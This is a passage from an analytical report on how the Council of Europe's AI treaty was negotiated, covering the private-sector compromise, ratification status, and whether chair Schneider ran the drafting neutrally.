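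Hoxtell also gives the Commission too much credit for the coverage of companies that work for public bodies. The American wording of June 2023 already covered AI used "by or on behalf of" the state, and Hoxtell describes the provision as mostly uncontentious for the United States.

The Commission therefore made only a small gain. If the United States ratified, it could probably argue that existing consumer and anti-discrimination law, agency guidance and the companies' voluntary commitments together met the duty, without any new promise from Congress. Hoxtell's description of the treaty as exempting most private-sector activities is nonetheless too strong. The Council of Europe accurately describes the treaty on its website as covering private actors and offering two ways to comply, but it does not explain how much weaker one of them can be.

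### What the compromise bought

The compromise secured signatures from all five governments that had reportedly threatened to stay out, as intended, but none of them has ratified the treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, as did the EU. Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025.

Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, who has rescinded the executive order that guided the American negotiators. Until the United States ratifies, it has no duty to carry out the treaty's rules, even those for its own government agencies.

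The EU has gone further and ratified the treaty, in May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) provided that the Union would implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission proposed ratification on 3 June 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025). European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

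That is the only ratification listed in the Treaty Database. The latest entry, from 29 June 2026, adds Albania, bringing the signatories to 20 states and the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and its 27 countries are not joining individually, so those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

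## How did Schneider manage the two sides, and was he neutral?

Schneider moved the bargaining into closed meetings of governments, drafted much of the text with the Secretariat, and kept it general enough to fit very different legal systems. He openly wanted a treaty that reached beyond Europe. That goal helped the Americans more than the Commission on the question of private companies. The more serious charge, that he and the Secretariat pushed American arguments and set others aside, comes from anonymous sources.

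### Who closed the drafting?

Participants disagreed about whether the committee had ever decided to create the closed Drafting Group. According to the January 2023 minutes (Council of Europe, *3rd Plenary Meeting*, 2023), the committee had done so at its second plenary in September 2022.

The International Chamber of Commerce, a business association with observer status, gave a different account in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (dated 2022, which must be a mistake for 2023). It wrote that the United States had proposed the group in September, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, and that the committee had not formally approved the idea by consensus. The Secretariat had nonetheless recorded it in the minutes as approved.

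Euractiv reported much the same in January 2023. According to the passages Statewatch quotes, the United States wanted closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Anonymous sources also said that the United States had pressured the Secretariat, which wanted it to sign the treaty.

The ICC's account deserves some weight because the ICC took part in the September meeting and, as a business association, had little reason to embarrass the United States, although the decision shut it out too. Its summary of that meeting, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), doesn't mention a Drafting Group, but that proves little, since the summary is short and mostly about the treaty's content.

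Both versions could be partly true. Committees often decide without a vote, when the chair concludes that nobody objects. But the EU delegation had told the same meeting that its member states could not yet take official positions, so silence from those states, more than half the voting members, may not have meant consent. No published account describes what Schneider said at that moment. In January the committee adopted the September minutes "as amended", without recording what it had changed.

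The sources agree that observers asked the January plenary to reconsider the decision, and that four member states supported letting them follow the drafting more closely. The ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations, and reports that the United Kingdom and the EU then suggested upholding the decision and the other countries agreed. The Drafting Group now had the committee's consent, whatever had happened in September.

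According to Hoxtell, the Commission first favoured open drafting that included civil society, but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United Kingdom and the United States. This is probably right, since Hoxtell cites interviews with the Commission's own representative and someone from civil society. The Americans may have proposed closed drafting, but they needed European support to get it.

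### What Schneider told the observers

Six organisations had written to Schneider before the January meeting, asking to join the Drafting Group or at least to observe its work. They included AlgorithmWatch, the legal charity Fair Trials and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group.

Schneider replied that the committee had already made its decision, so the voting members would have to choose whether to revise it. This put the burden of persuasion on those who wanted open drafting, although it should have fallen on those who wanted closed meetings if the ICC was right about September. Schneider's position was formally sound, however, because the committee had adopted the amended September minutes earlier in the same meeting.

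He also argued that involving outside groups in a negotiation did not mean opening every step of it to them. These groups had helped CAHAI with the preparatory work and had commented on the zero draft. He proposed holding a plenary before and after every Drafting Group meeting. Within a few days of each meeting, observers would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and could propose amendments until the next plenary. The committee endorsed this plan.

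Schneider later gave other reasons. "The delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in," he told Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, in *AI regulation*, published shortly before the final round of talks. Otherwise, he said, they could not compromise and then convince their governments that they had given everything. In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, a London research institute, he wrote that potential parties drafted the treaty because states would need their parliaments' approval to ratify it. Officials told Hoxtell that leaks had also complicated the talks. One source for this was a member of the CAI Bureau, who may have been Schneider.

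Three critics from the Center for AI and Digital Policy replied in *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They blamed the closed drafting on the example of the Budapest Convention, which was meant to help police forces cooperate. They argued that the Council of Europe's recent revision of its data protection convention, in which civil society took part, was a better model. They also considered closed drafting contrary to the CAI's terms of reference, and Hoxtell agrees.

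Schneider's plan gave observers regular consultation, but this was much less useful to them in practice. Hoxtell reports that the Drafting Group's papers were confidential, so organisations could not ask their own members for advice. They had little time to comment and often had to repeat written points aloud in the plenary to be sure that governments acknowledged them. Closed drafting was less of a problem for companies, which were largely content with the direction of the talks and whose attendance fell considerably after July 2023.

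Schneider didn't fully keep to the plan either. The Drafting Group met informally in July and again in September 2023, with no plenary in between. According to Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023), the committee had cancelled a plenary scheduled for September. Euractiv expected only one more plenary before the session that would adopt the text, but there were three.

Schneider and the Bureau tried to keep those outside the Drafting Group involved. On 4 October they met the delegations that were not in the group, reported on the two informal meetings and answered questions, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting* (2023). They also scheduled the Drafting Group's December session before the plenary so that observers could respond to its latest work.

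### Negotiating from the chair's text

Schneider finished the revised zero draft only the week before he presented it in January 2023. He asked delegations to accept it as a basis for negotiation and agree on the order of the chapters, and told them they did not need to comment on its substance yet. They agreed without giving up their positions and began with the final provisions and the preamble, leaving the dispute over private companies for later.

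Schneider also kept HUDERIA out of the treaty. This was a detailed method, recommended by CAHAI, for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ICC reports a long discussion about whether to include it. Slovakia warned that requiring it for private uses of AI would be problematic and might reduce uptake.

Schneider proposed that the treaty contain a general duty to assess risks, with some defined steps, and that HUDERIA become a separate, non-binding document, which the committee would finish after the treaty. Delegations agreed. This left each country free to choose its own method and removed one reason not to join.

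Schneider had a large part in wording the July 2023 draft. In the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), an asterisk marks 22 of the first 25 articles as proposals by him and the Secretariat, including those on scope, transparency, remedies and risk assessment.

His article on scope is evidence against the claim that he consistently took the American side. It applied the treaty to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without the limit to the public sector that the United States had proposed weeks earlier. Schneider may have expected the article to change, but someone determined to promote the American position could have included that limit.

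Other parts of the draft gave governments more room by letting them apply its principles "in a manner appropriate to" their own legal systems and keep exceptions that their national law and international obligations already allowed, including for national security. The Americans liked flexibility, but the EU's governments were reportedly the ones that wanted the national security exemption.

Where delegations could not agree, the draft often showed their alternatives side by side. The preamble has three versions of a passage on privacy and personal data, which differ in how they refer to the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. One limits the reference to countries that have joined that convention, and another adds the words "as applicable". Either wording would have reassured a country outside the convention, such as Canada, that the AI treaty would not indirectly bind it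 to the convention's terms.

Schneider told Swissinfo that, when in doubt, he would rather include another amendment, even one he was sure could not win a majority. This was fair to the delegations, since each could see its position on paper. It also postponed the hardest choices. The opt-in and opt-out models were both still under consideration as the final round approached.

### Narrowing the choices

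From October 2023 the talks followed a cycle in which the plenary commented on the text, the Drafting Group negotiated over it, and Schneider and the Secretariat prepared new wording on the Drafting Group's instructions. The Commission and the United States both belonged to that group.

The table draws on the October minutes and two later Council of Europe records, *9th Bureau Meeting* (2024) and *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024).

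| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24–26 October 2023 | The plenary comments on Chapters I to IV; the Drafting Group asks Schneider and the Secretariat for proposals |
| 14 and 22 November | The Drafting Group meets informally online |
| 5–8 December | The Drafting Group meets, then the plenary; the second reading ends |
| 18 December | All delegations receive the amended text |
| 12 January 2024 | The Bureau reviews the provisions on scope, national security, remedies and risk assessment |
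| 17–18 January | The Drafting Group meets informally and suggests new wording |
| 19 January | All delegations receive that wording and a summary of the discussion |
| 23–26 January | The plenary begins the third and final reading |

At the January plenary, Schneider asked delegations to stop bringing new proposals, leave the text in black alone, and look for compromises on the outstanding parts, which were in red. With about six weeks left before the final session, he could hardly have let them reopen everything.

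This was hardest on the observers, because governments had negotiated the black text in meetings closed to observers. The latest version had also gone out on the Friday before the plenary opened on Tuesday. Participants complained to Swissinfo that this way of working made it impossible for campaign groups to correct compromises that governments had already reached. Delegations raised new points anyway, on subjects such as media freedom, children's rights and AI's use of water and energy.

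### The case for a treaty beyond Europe

Schneider defended a flexible treaty mainly by pointing to the countries it could attract. In February 2024 he told the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that it could become the first global treaty on AI. He argued in Swissinfo that other countries would not want to sign if the committee considered only what was good for Europe. Without the countries with the largest AI industries, he said, Europe would remain a "closed club".

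Schneider develops the argument in his Chatham House essay by comparing AI to engines. Countries regulate vehicles, machinery, drivers and fuel separately rather than through a single "engine law", and they harmonise the rules for air traffic far more than those for roads. He thought AI would need a similar variety of rules, with the treaty supplying common principles and each country working out the details.

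He also wrote that Europeans could not simply transfer their human rights system, built around the European Convention on Human Rights and its court in Strasbourg, to a global treaty. He described managing the expectations of some European states and civil society groups about private companies in important non-European countries as one of the biggest challenges. He didn't describe a similar effort with American expectations.

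Two heads of delegation supported parts of this argument at EuroDIG, a European conference on internet governance, in June 2024. Their remarks come from Digital Watch's *Main Topic 3* (2024), a machine-made transcript with obvious errors. David Fairchild of Canada said that most countries had no national AI law to build on. He had often told the meeting that an international treaty did not need the EU's AI Act, which did not please the Commission. Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain had wanted something more ambitious, including specific rights for people affected by AI, but he accepted general principles as the only way to keep some countries on board.

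Swissinfo correctly objected that nothing in the CAI's terms of reference required as many countries as possible to sign. The terms called for "a global view of the subject" and inclusive consultation with international partners. But Schneider was not alone in seeking global reach. In its June 2022 order, the Committee of Ministers had asked for general principles and openness to non-member states. The July 2023 preamble also called for a "globally applicable legal framework", in a passage that delegations had provisionally agreed.

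Still, a treaty can be open to a country without containing the terms that country wants. The ministers had not told the committee how much protection to give up for more signatures, or that it had to secure US participation. Schneider had his own view on that question. At EuroDIG he recalled that people had criticised him in the media as "too inviting" to non-Europeans, and said that he and the Secretariat had been convinced that global reach was important.

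That conviction strengthened the American position on private companies, because Washington could offer its signature in return for looser rules. But the Commission and many EU governments also put broad participation first.

### The charge of bias

According to a Euractiv report quoted by Swissinfo, people "familiar with the discussions" said that Schneider, as chair, and the Secretariat had not been neutral. They said the two had pushed the arguments of the United States and other observer countries "while putting aside contradicting ones". The quoted passage does not identify these people or give an example of an argument that Schneider set aside, so outsiders cannot check the accusation.

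The minutes don't clear Schneider either. They contain nothing that directly supports the accusation, but they rarely name countries, and the Secretariat, which faces the same accusation, wrote them.

Switzerland's own position lends the charge some support. Swissinfo reports that the Swiss delegation favoured the opt-in model, although it doesn't give a source. The government approved the delegation's mandate on 16 September 2022, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland's participation in negotiations on artificial intelligence* (2022). Schneider was a senior official of that government while he chaired the talks. Swissinfo calls him the "Swiss chief negotiator", which makes it unclear whether he also represented Switzerland. He told Swissinfo that as chair he acted as a moderator and was not allowed to express his opinion.

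In 2025 a member of the Swiss parliament asked the government about the accusation that Switzerland had helped to water down the treaty under American pressure. The government neither admitted nor denied this in its answer of 14 May, in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. It said the wording on private companies took account of different legal systems, particularly outside Europe, and that such differences mattered for Switzerland too. The government has also decided not to adopt the EU's AI Act.

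Switzerland therefore had its own reasons to want flexible rules for companies, and its position can be explained without American pressure. Statewatch reports that Switzerland also asked in 2022 for the zero draft to be made public, so it didn't seem especially secretive. But the flexible treaty that Schneider thought right for the world also suited his employer, so it was reasonable to be suspicious.

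Euractiv suggested that the Swiss had a more personal motive, since a diplomatic success might help Alain Berset, a former Swiss interior minister who was a leading candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Berset declined to comment. Schneider told Swissinfo that he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset probably wouldn't recognise him.

Berset got the post and took office on 18 September 2024, according to the Council of Europe, but that doesn't show that his candidacy affected the talks. The theory also explains too little, since Switzerland could have taken credit for a successful treaty whether or not it covered private companies.

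Schneider called the accusation of bias unfair and said that all sides accused him of neglecting their positions. Complaints from every side would be modest evidence of balance, but those reported in the press came mainly from people who wanted a stricter treaty. He described himself as a "service provider", which understates his role, since he drafted much of the text. The evidence suggests that he gave delegations a fair chance to present their proposals but was not neutral about the treaty's scope.

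Schneider's supporters told Swissinfo, also anonymously, that he had a tough job and that going global was the right approach. They said Council of Europe treaties are usually abstract because governments have to fit them into different legal systems. At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos, who headed an EU delegation that had wanted a stronger treaty, praised Schneider's work as chair. This is some evidence in Schneider's favor, though Schneider had invited him to the panel and was moderating it.
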